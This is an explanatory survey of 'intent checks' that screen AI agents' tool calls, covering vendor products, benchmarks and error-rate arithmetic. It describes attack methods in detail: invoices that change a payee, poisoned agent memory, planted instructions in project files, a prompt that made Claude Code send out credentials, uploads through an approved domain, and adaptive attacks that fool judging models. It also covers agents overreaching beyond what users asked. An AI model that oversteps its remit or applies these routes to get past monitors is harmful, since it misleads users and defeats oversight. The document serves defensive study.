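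The size of the gap is harder to apply to real work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a live database. Each saw one planted command among many ordinary prompts, and people might do better if a product asked them only about the few risky actions. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which suits a classifier with a long list of rules about dangerous commands. Overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving, and auto mode missed more of it in the March tests. Anthropic also commissioned the study of its own product and doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked during the study.

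In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would like more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Those claims come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds.

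Another outside company, Apollo Research, planted synthetic attacks in records of real programming sessions. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. In response, Anthropic improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A language model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting of the main study, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs.

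Based on this evidence, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, unless the user had chosen another setting. It later extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan, and on 22 October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic now recommends manual review mainly for high-stakes changes to live systems.

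Some customers set similar limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking every call when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but unless we know how many of the blocks were correct, it could equally be evidence of false blocks.

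### How much other companies' checks read

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, shows the reviewing model more. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network. Only actions that need to leave the sandbox go to the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts.

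Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Auto-review could compare an account number with the invoice, but it would also read any false correction in the invoice. In Trębacz and colleagues' synthetic tests, it stopped 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of injections, but human and automated red teams still misled it into approving commands. In Trajectory Labs' test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, although the sandbox may account for part of that difference. These results don't show which design is better, because the two companies used different test cases and models.

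Microsoft offers a task adherence check to developers who build their own agents. *Keeping Agents on Track* (katelynrothney, 2025) introduced it as a test of whether a proposed tool call matches the user's request and the developer's instructions. The developer sends a list of the available tools and the conversation so far, which can include messages from tools. The check returns true or false, with a reason if it finds a problem.

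In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks how much data they have used this month, and the agent tries to change their data plan. In another, an office worker asks the agent to write an email to a client about a missed deadline, and the agent tries to send it. The check flags both calls. The second example shows an unstated limit, since some users who say "write an email" do want it sent, but the check flags sending until they ask for it. The examples all involve the wrong tool, although Microsoft says the check also covers improper inputs to the right tool.

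The check in Google's Chrome browser receives the least information of the four. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that reviews each action after the browser's agent has planned it. The Critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so content from a malicious page can't reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that this gives the Critic less context, but argues that its job is also simpler, since it only has to approve or reject the action. A variant of the Critic decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent can go there.

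Neither Google nor Microsoft publishes error rates for its check. Google runs automated attacks on Chrome's agent and measures how often they succeed after each change to the software, but Parker gives none of the results. Microsoft says only that it has tested task adherence on English text, and it advises developers to test the check on their own applications. Microsoft still lists the check as a preview.

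### Adding a second safeguard

When Chrome's Critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the agent, which makes a new plan. Repeated failures can return control to the user. Chrome also involves the user in the most consequential actions. The agent asks for confirmation before it opens a banking site, and it tries to pause before it makes a payment or sends a message so that the user can approve the step or complete it by hand.

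Approval fatigue undermines user confirmation, but Chrome asks for it only at a few important steps. That should make people more likely to read the prompts, although Google has published no evidence that they do. For the electricity bill, the confirmation is probably more useful than the Critic, if it shows the payee and the user recognises a wrong one.

Microsoft leaves more to the developer. A developer who calls the check directly can log the result, block the tool call or ask a person. Logging alone would not protect the user, because the payment would still go through.

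Oracle's prototype, the Intent Authorization Engine, combines an intent check with a separate policy check. The system records the user's request, restricts it to a specific task with a time limit, and prevents the agent from changing it. Each action must then pass both checks. The intent check tests whether the action matches the task. A policy engine, which is ordinary software that applies written rules, determines whether the company allows the agent to take that action for that user.

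In Oracle's example, a user asks to see this month's sales report. Reading the report passes both the intent check and the policy engine. The agent then tries to delete the report, which the user's permissions would allow, but the intent check blocks the deletion because the user only asked to see it. Finally, the agent tries to read another team's private report. The intent check might let this through, since it resembles the request, but the policy engine blocks it.

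Oracle's prototype is a demonstration, not a service customers can buy, and Oracle publishes no error rates for it. A payment to a changed payee could also pass both checks unless someone had written a rule limiting payments to accounts the company had already verified.

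## How are intent checks tested, and how much useful work do they block?

Most evidence on how well intent checks work comes from researchers. They usually give an agent simulated emails, files and bank accounts, plant prompt injections in some of the data, and compare what the agent does with and without a defence.

### Three measures

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, use three measures that have become standard:

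- **Attack success rate:** the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeds.
- **Benign utility:** the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still completes the user's task, with no side effects that the attacker wanted.

He et al. leave out the condition about side effects. They count the task of paying the electricity bill as completed even if the agent also forwards the user's inbox to a stranger.

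The attack success rate is misleading when reported alone. A check that blocks every tool call would reduce it to 0%, but both utility figures would also be 0% because the agent could not do useful tasks such as paying a bill.

A weak model can look safe for much the same reason. In the 2024 tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, the attacker's task succeeded in 0.95% of cases with Cohere's Command R+ and 47.69% with GPT-4o. But without an attack, Command R+ completed only 25% of users' tasks, while GPT-4o completed 69%. A model that can't reliably complete its user's tasks often fails at the attacker's task too, even when it tries to follow the injected instructions.

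Benign utility can also miss lost work that only utility under attack measures. For example, a filter that discards suspicious emails may do no damage in a clean mailbox, but once an attacker sends an injection, the filter may discard an invoice the user needs along with it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, combine two of the measures into one score:

net resilient performance = benign utility × (1 − attack success rate)

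In these tests, GPT-4o completed 79% of tasks without an attack, and attacks on it succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, so it scored 0.79 × (1 − 0.644), or about 28%. An agent that does nothing scores 0, as it should. However, an agent that completes every task but falls for half the attacks scores 50%, and so does one that completes half its tasks and resists every attack, although a bank would much prefer the second.

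### AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench

The first version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and about 70 tools across its four environments. It pairs each user task with every attacker's task from the same environment, which gives 629 attacked cases. In the banking environment, for example, one user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and one attacker's task is to send as much money as possible to another account. Later versions have more attackers' tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations. Two papers that report results on AgentDojo may therefore not have used the same cases.

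Ordinary code checks whether the user and the attacker each succeeded by comparing the environment before and after the run. It can check, for example, whether money left the account and where it went. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They also wrote out the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, so testers can plant the injection in data the agent will read.

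Agent Security Bench covers more kinds of attack but uses simpler tasks. It has ten agents in fields such as finance and online retail, with 50 tasks, 20 ordinary tools and 400 attack tools. Besides indirect injection, it tests attacks through the user's prompt, the system prompt and the agent's memory. Zhang and colleagues count a task as completed if the agent uses every tool the task requires, and an attack as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tool. They assume the attacker has already added that tool to the agent's toolkit.

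This makes scoring easy, but it leaves out attacks that change the payee, which need only the ordinary payment tool and a different account number. A check that compares tool names with a plan and ignores the arguments could score very well on this benchmark and still let the agent pay the wrong person.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo is too easy a test for defences that hold the agent to its first plan. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. AgentDojo's documents also contain few helpful instructions, so a defence can make the agent ignore every instruction in them with little loss of useful work. Real websites and emails contain many instructions that the agent needs to follow, such as a request to log in before checking out.

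Li and colleagues' benchmark, also called AgentDyn, has 60 user tasks in shopping, software development on GitHub, and daily life. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent has to follow. For example, a bank may email a one-time password when a payment exceeds $500. The agent then has to find the email and enter the password, although the user mentioned neither. In another case, a web page tells the agent to click a link to download an electricity bill.

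The tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps across about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo. Combining them with 28 attackers' tasks gives 560 attacked cases. Li and colleagues plant injections only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page but not in the page's main text.

They tested ten defences. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results included these:

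| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tool Filter has the model choose its tools before it reads any outside data, then removes the rest. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5% without reducing benign utility. But on AgentDyn, it usually removed a tool that the agent needed later. For example, a model asked to pay a bill might not expect to need email, and so be unable to fetch the one-time password sent there.

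DRIFT also starts with a plan, but it has a second component that can approve departures from the plan, which probably explains why it completes more tasks. Progent roughly maintained task completion on AgentDojo, but Li and colleagues found that it set permissions less accurately when there were more tools to choose from. Its mistakes accumulated over a long task until it was blocking almost all useful actions.

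With every model tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL got the same results as an agent that does nothing. Li and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL's fixed program. But *AutoDojo* (2026), a paper on another benchmark, leaves CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Better policies might have improved the score, although they couldn't have added a missing step to the program.

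*AutoDojo* also sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. In 12 tasks, the request doesn't specify what the agent should do. In 30, it leaves out a value, as in a request to pay the electricity bill. The other 18 requests are fully specified, but the agent may still run into something unexpected, such as a demand for a password.

The test probably makes the defences look worse than they would in a product, because the agents could not get help from a user. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation when something unexpected came up, so Li and colleagues told them all to finish without asking. This makes the results comparable. The results are most relevant to agents that run unattended.

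AgentDyn is more informative about lost work than about security. With no added defence, the standard injection succeeded in 5.0% of cases against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Handwritten attacks adapted to the scenarios raised those rates only to 5.6% and 3.0%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models, and say they mainly aimed to measure how useful a defended agent remains. Some newer papers, such as *StepGuard* (2026), test their checks on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

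### Eight defences on one small model

He and colleagues compared eight defences, including their own, PIPETTE, on Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters. They tested five published static attacks, each on 420 cases from AgentDojo, and measured benign utility on its 97 user tasks.

Only three of the eight defenses, CaMeL, MELON and PIPETTE, are intent checks. PIPETTE trains the agent to check its own planned calls against the request. The other five defenses deal with the outside data. Spotlighting marks the data as untrusted, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. PromptGuard, PIGuard and DataSentinel try to detect injections and discard the text that contains them.

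The first two results columns cover ChatInject, an attack that imitates the formatting used to separate the user's words from other text. The times are averages per task without an attack, and each range covers AgentDojo's four environments.

| Defence | Attack success, ChatInject | Utility under attack, ChatInject | Average attack success, five attacks | Benign utility | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
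| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 33.29% | 61.86% | 3.5–7.7 |
| Spotlighting | 45.71% | 28.33% | 29.14% | 57.73% | 4.5–8.5 |
| Sandwiching | 17.38% | 47.38% | 17.10% | 60.82% | 3.9–9.1 |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 10.29% | 63.92% | 4.2–8.8 |
| PIGuard | 1.43% | 30.95% | 3.33% | 63.92% | 4.8–9.2 |
| DataSentinel | 30.24% | 25.00% | 23.38% | 57.73% | 15.5–43.8 |
| MELON | 5.95% | 23.81% | 3.86% | 54.64% | 8.9–21.2 |
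| CaMeL | 0.95% | 33.81% | 1.71% | 57.73% | Not reported |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 0.48% | 64.95% | 3.5–8.3 |

PromptGuard let through the fewest ChatInject attacks, 1 out of 420, compared with 4 for CaMeL and 6 for the PIPETTE-trained agent. But the agent completed only 68 of the 420 user tasks with PromptGuard, fewer than the 134 it completed with no defence. It completed 142 with CaMeL and 244 with PIPETTE. Choosing PromptGuard over PIPETTE would therefore have prevented five successful attacks but left 176 more tasks undone.

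This problem doesn't show up in PromptGuard's benign utility, because PromptGuard seldom discards clean data. Its protection also varies by attack. An attack that uses knowledge of the agent's tools still succeeded in 31.19% of cases, so testing with ChatInject alone would have greatly overstated PromptGuard's safety.

PIPETTE does best on most of these measures, but He and colleagues are comparing their own method with other people's. They trained it on AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo. The two benchmarks have no tasks in common, but they share tools for email, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals are similar. Using such a small model may also put CaMeL at a disadvantage, because CaMeL needs the model to write a program for the whole task. With Llama 3.1 8B, a somewhat larger model, CaMeL and PIPETTE had the same benign utility, 41.24%, but PIPETTE still had clearly higher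 utility under attack.

The ranking also changes with the benchmark. On Agent Security Bench, Qwen3-4B had higher average utility under attack with sandwiching than with PIPETTE, but sandwiching let more attacks through. PIGuard and MELON were worse at stopping attacks there than on AgentDojo.

PIPETTE adds little running time because the agent does the checking in its own reasoning. It changed the average time per task by between −0.5 and +0.6 seconds. With MELON, the agent took roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long as it did with no defense. He et al. left CaMeL out of the timing comparison because its planner may have to rewrite the program an unpredictable number of times. The figures also exclude PIPETTE's training, which developers do once for each model.

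### False blocks in a long session

Benchmarks score whole tasks, but users notice individual blocks. Even the 0.4% false-block rate of Claude Code's auto mode can mean a few wrongly blocked calls a day for an agent that makes hundreds.

If a check wrongly blocks a share f of harmless calls, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false block in n calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

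At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a 100-call session would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰) of at least one false block. A seven-call task, about the average length in AgentDyn, would have only a 3% chance. At the 8.5% false-block rate of auto mode's first stage alone, the seven-call task would have a 46% chance.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a check relies on a wrong assumption about how a company deploys its software, it may block the same harmless command repeatedly. At the same overall error rate, false blocks would then affect fewer sessions, but those sessions would be much more frustrating.

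### Why most blocks can be wrong

A check with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmful calls are rare. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is harmful, and that the check catches 83% of those, which corresponds to the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for overreach. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a million calls would divide up like this:

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls |
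|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | About 4,000 |
| Allowed | 17 | About 995,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Of the roughly 4,083 blocks, 83 (about 2%) are correct. This share depends heavily on how common harmful calls are. If one call in 100 were harmful, perhaps because someone was flooding the mailbox with injections, about 68% of blocks would be correct.

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but a plausible one for ordinary work. OpenAI's rate of about one serious flag per 1,600 programming tasks would be about one per 11,000 calls if each task took seven calls. Every task in AgentDojo's attacked cases contains an injection, so a company can't use those results to estimate what share of blocks will be correct in normal use.

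A check can be worth having even if 98% of its blocks are false. In this example, it stops 83 of the 100 harmful calls and makes about 48 false blocks for each one it stops. If a false block only makes the agent try another method, 48 of them do less harm than one deleted database. But if every block goes to a person, they will see about 49 requests for each real danger and will likely develop approval fatigue.

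For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall roughly fifty-fold, to about 0.008%. Catching every harmful call would barely help, because it would add only 17 correct blocks to the 83.

### What small samples can show

He and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, because each case can take around 250 attempts. In one of those tests no attack succeeded, but by the usual 95% standard that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is still 5% when p is 7.2%. For any test with no successes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

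Instead of sampling the 40 cases at random, He and colleagues also chose ones in which a static attack had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. This makes the test harder, and they advise against reading its results as an estimate for all 420.

The 17% miss rate in the calculation above also comes from a small sample of 52 cases, so the check might plausibly miss between 9 and 30 of the 100 harmful calls.

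Some of the differences in the table of eight defences could also be due to chance. PromptGuard's 1 successful attack in 420 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, and PIPETTE's 6 with a rate of about 0.7% to 3.1%. Because these ranges overlap, the test doesn't firmly establish which of the two stops more ChatInject attacks. The difference in completed tasks, 68 against 244, is far too large to be chance. PIPETTE's benign utility was 64.95% and the undefended agent's was 61.86%, a difference of only three tasks out of 97, which could be chance.

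Even a published margin of error can be too narrow. Debenedetti and colleagues give GPT-4o's benign utility as 69%, plus or minus 3.6 percentage points. That margin matches a sample size of 629, but AgentDojo has only 97 different user tasks. A sample of 97 would give a margin of about 9 points.

It takes about 300 test cases without a single success to show that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, and about 30,000 to show that it succeeds less than once in 10,000. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of attack tested, and a real attacker can try something else.

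## Why do some harmful actions get past an intent check?

An intent check misses some harmful actions because the judging model makes mistakes, which a better model would make less often. It misses others because of its design, and an attacker who finds a weakness there can exploit it repeatedly.

### The right tool with the wrong argument

If a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill and the payee has been changed, a check that compares only the tool or action with the request will allow the payment. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes this error from choosing the wrong tool, such as sending money when the user asked the agent to request $30.

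In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) generated 200 attacks, each of which altered one argument of a tool call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email or the location of a file. A list of permitted tools let all 200 through, and so did a check that tested only whether the action matched the request. Tracing each value to its source and blocking those from injected documents let 101 through. Their own system, IntentFlow, also compares each sensitive value with what the user authorised, and it let 24 through. All 24 changed the content of a message, calendar entry or file.

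Checking where a value came from doesn't catch a wrong value from a trusted source. In 50 further cases, the agent took a wrong value from genuine internal material, such as the legal team's address from the company directory when the user had said "my manager". The source check allowed all 50, while IntentFlow blocked them all.

However, Ameur and colleagues made the task easier than it would be in a product. The benchmark is synthetic, and it supplied IntentFlow with what the user had authorised, which arguments were sensitive and which documents contained injections. When IntentFlow had to identify the sensitive arguments in other companies' tools itself, it missed about 26% of them.

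IntentFlow accepts a recipient only if it appears in the request or in a manually maintained directory. For the electricity bill, this rule would block any account number that the agent found only in an invoice, including the supplier's. If the directory already listed the supplier's account, comparing the account numbers would be simple. Otherwise, the user would have to confirm the payment.

Asking the user to confirm helps most with values the system can't look up. In a separate test with 30 ordinary requests that needed a database address, the strict version of IntentFlow completed only 14. A version that asked the user about unresolved addresses completed 28 and still blocked every attack. But Ameur and colleagues simulated a user who always answers correctly, and real users are unlikely to do that because of approval fatigue.

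### Steps that are acceptable one at a time

Some harm comes from combining actions that could each pass a check on their own. A rule that caps each payment at €120 allows five payments of €100. An agent might also read the user's bank statement to find out whether last month's bill went through, then email the supplier a query with the statement attached. A judge could reasonably approve reading the statement, and it could also approve an email to the supplier, but together these actions disclose the user's finances to the supplier.

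Checks that treat each call separately are the most vulnerable. IntentFlow keeps no record of earlier decisions. It would examine each call in a chain of calls, but Ameur and colleagues didn't test any chains. PlanGuard has a related gap because it doesn't count repeated calls.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months testing agents. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the team led agents in small steps to reveal secrets. The team also warns that permission to write files can amount to permission to run programs, because another program may later execute what the agent wrote. A check on the agent's calls would show only a file edit.

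Checking totals and counts catches repeated payments, and AP2's mandates already include a condition on recurrence. To protect the bank statement, the system has to track where the data goes. CaMeL's labels stay with a value from one step to the next, so a policy can block sending the statement to an outsider, however many steps come between. A judge that reviews the whole run, as AlignmentCheck does, may also detect the combination of steps, but it has to read more text, some of which an attacker may have influenced.

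### A checker that reads the attacker's text

A language model that judges an agent can be fooled in much the same way as the agent. NVIDIA's team found that presenting a malicious request in a setting where it looked legitimate was remarkably effective. A judge may also approve a dangerous action because that kind of action is common. Programming agents routinely have to install packages and run tests, so a judge tends to allow these commands, even when an attacker controls the code being run.

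One possible remedy is to have a model describe the call and let fixed rules make the decision. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model classifies a tool as directly fulfilling the request, necessary for fulfilling it, helpful but inessential, or irrelevant, and access rules use that classification. If the system can't parse the model's answer, it treats the call as high-risk and irrelevant. This protects against garbled answers, but not against wrong answers in the correct format. The model also reads earlier tool results, which an attacker may have written.

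Other defences judge the text that the agent reads, not what the agent does next. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that this works badly because an attacker can keep rewording an injection, without changing its goal, until a detector no longer recognises it. Rewording the injection doesn't change the user's request, so the request is a better basis for the decision.

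That argument favours intent checks over text filters, but text can still mislead a judging model. AgentVisor and Claude Code's auto mode reduce this risk by keeping raw tool results away from the judge, but the judge then lacks some facts. Ordinary software is better for exact comparisons, such as looking up an account number, because persuasive text doesn't affect it.

### Requests that hand over authority

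When a user makes a request such as "do what this email asks", an intent check has no independent statement of what the user wants. All successful attacks on SIEVE in its AgentLure tests involved such requests.

A user can also authorise a harmful action without realising it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt the researcher had written. The prompt looked routine but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeated runs. The model's safeguards rely on the user's intent, and here the harmful instruction came from the user.

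Every design that trusts the request has this weakness. In PlanGuard, Gong and Deng call the user's instruction "the absolute root of trust", so a plan based on the employee's prompt would probably have included the theft. Vague requests cause a milder version of the problem, as Ji and colleagues found with auto mode.

A system can limit what it delegates, for instance by letting a document supply installation steps but no new recipients. That wouldn't have helped the employee, because the employee's own prompt named the destination. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked in that case, such as keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

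### Intent taken from a corrupted source

PlanGuard's planner isn't given retrieved text, but it is given the tool definitions. If an attacker has written or altered one of them, the plan may be wrong before the agent starts work, and the check will then enforce the wrong plan. Approving a tool once isn't enough, because the provider of a remote tool can change how it behaves afterwards, as Anthropic points out.

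Stored memory can cause the same failure much later. Suppose an injection in March makes the agent save a note that the electricity supplier has a new account. In April, the agent prepares to pay that account, and a check that relies on the notes approves the payment because the details match. An SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos compares a poisoned memory to a backdoor that loads in every session. NVIDIA's team altered some agents' memory directly.

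An attacker could also plant an instruction in the file where a project keeps its standing instructions. Auto mode's classifier reads that file, so the planted instruction could reach both the agent and its checker. Conseca's trusted context and IntentFlow's directory have the same weakness, and Ameur and colleagues exclude a compromised directory from the threats IntentFlow is meant to stop.

The SC Media article recommends logging every write to memory as a security event. Anthropic expects agents to increasingly need classifiers that scan what they load at the start of a session. For payments, a stricter rule seems sensible, one that lets the agent read the list of known payees but only lets the user change it.

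### Harm in the answer itself

An intent check has no action to examine when the agent only replies with text. If a false invoice convinces the agent that a supplier has a new account, the agent may give the user the new account number, and the user may then make the payment by hand. Gong and Deng leave harmful text out of PlanGuard's scope because they consider unauthorised actions far more likely to do irreversible damage. That is a reasonable priority, but a user who believes the text may take the irreversible action themselves.

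A reply can also leak secrets. NVIDIA's testers could often get the agent to reveal credentials in the chat, even where network restrictions stopped them from sending the credentials out directly. Several of the agents held one person's credentials but responded to anyone with access to the internal network. The remedies are to restrict who can use the agent and to keep secrets out of anything it can read. Neither remedy stops the agent from giving false information. To guard against that, the user needs a link to the source and some reason to trust the source.

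The 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow involve a similar problem inside a tool call. The agent emails the right person, but an attacker has influenced what the email says. Comparing recipients can't catch that, and a check on the wording would have to determine whether the user would have wanted to send a message they never dictated.

### Why static tests overstate safety

A real attacker can see what fails and adapt the next attempt instead of repeating a static attack. On a benchmark of prompt injections, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could produce an increase of that size, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

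He et al. compared the most successful static attack on each of seven defences with the most successful adaptive one. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive attacks' average was 11.5 percentage points higher. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the adaptive figures cover only the cases the researchers had chosen as vulnerable.

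Some tests don't measure even static attacks properly. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that counted 43 injections as attacks even though 39 of them never reached the agent, which could make agents look safer than they were. The benchmark also made agents look less safe than they were by counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task needed that tool too. When Shaw checked the arguments passed to the tool instead, the number of successful attacks in 258 runs fell from 56 to 3.

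*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence against static testing. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations, attack success rates against most of these defences were near zero. The researchers adapted automated attacks to each defence and also ran a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants.

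| Defences | How they work | Success of adaptive attacks | Do they resemble an intent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Change the prompt | Above 95% | No |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on known attacks | 96% to 100% | No |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% | No |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% | No |
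| DataSentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from a set task | Bypassed in every case | No |
| MELON | Compares tool calls with and without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence | Partly |

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. This is the right standard for a public product, where one successful attacker is enough, but it doesn't mean that a typical participant could break every defence.

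Of the 12 defenses tested, only MELON compares tool calls. None of them checks calls against a plan or has a model judge each call against the request. For example, the tests included PromptGuard but not AlignmentCheck, which is from the same toolkit. The results therefore don't show that PlanGuard, SIEVE or AgentVisor would fail at similar rates. AttriGuard has held up much better against an automated attacker that knew how it worked.

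Nasr and colleagues' results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks proves little, and several of the plan-based checks have no other kind of evidence behind them. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers can never prove a defence robust, only try hard to break it and fail. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much it would cost a criminal to break them.

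### Model judges and fixed limits

According to the AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's post, attackers "routinely" subvert judging models. In the post itself, the team writes that three general techniques "reliably defeat" both safety instructions in a prompt and a second model that reviews the agent. The team argues that the first line of defence should be ordinary software, outside the model, that restricts who can use the agent, which files it can change and which network addresses it can reach. These limits still apply if an attacker persuades the model.

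The post gives no success rates. In most of its examples, the testers could talk to the agent directly, whereas intent checks generally assume that the user is honest. NVIDIA also makes one of the sandboxes it recommends. Still, Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about its own auto mode, which missed about 17% of overreach in its tests. It describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

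In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to bypass auto mode, according to Willison (2026). Earlier that month, Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) described Anthropic's position that auto mode reduces risk but does not eliminate it, and that users should still review high-risk changes.

The main reply to NVIDIA is that access limits can't distinguish a payment the user wants from one they don't. The SC Media article argues more generally that a sandbox doesn't protect against abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. It also cites a rule that an agent should do at most two of three things, all of which are required to pay an emailed bill: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and make external changes.

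Fixed limits can also allow too much. Anthropic restricted the network addresses that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, could contact, but it had to allow its own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The restriction did not block the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic then added a software check that each request carried the session's own credentials.

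That repair needed no judgement about intent, because Anthropic knew in advance which credentials were right. When the right answer is known in advance, a fixed limit is better than a judging model. A judge is more useful for questions that nobody can settle beforehand, such as whether cancelling a contract is part of paying a bill. But a judge can also keep the agent from finishing ordinary tasks. In Shaw's tests of a GPT-5.6 model, only one of 43 attacks succeeded without a defence. Adding a judge did not improve security, and the agent failed to complete 11.5% of ordinary tasks. One successful attack is too few to show that judges don't improve security.

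### What a check can guarantee

Ordinary software can guarantee, for example, that an agent never pays more than €120 at once or uses a tool that isn't in the plan, provided that every tool call goes through it. IntentFlow also computes a digital fingerprint of each approved call and checks it again just before the call runs, so nobody can swap the arguments in between.

Ameur and colleagues state a stronger property for the strict versions of IntentFlow: if the system allows a call outright, every sensitive argument has a value that the user's intent authorises and a source that the policy permits. This follows from how the program works, but only if it has correct information about which arguments are sensitive, what the user authorised and where each value came from. In two of the 50 cases with wrong values from trusted sources, the benchmark's record of the user's intent listed the wrong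 database address as authorised. A simpler check that relied on that record let both calls through.

A judging model offers no such guarantee. It can make a harmful call less likely to run, and tests can estimate by how much, but the estimate may not hold once an attacker adapts. Adding fixed rules doesn't remove the uncertainty if the rules depend on the model's answer. In the electricity bill example, software can guarantee that money goes only to accounts on the user's list of payees, but whether the list contains the right account depends on how the user verified it.

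## How do attackers and defenders work together on an AI agent?

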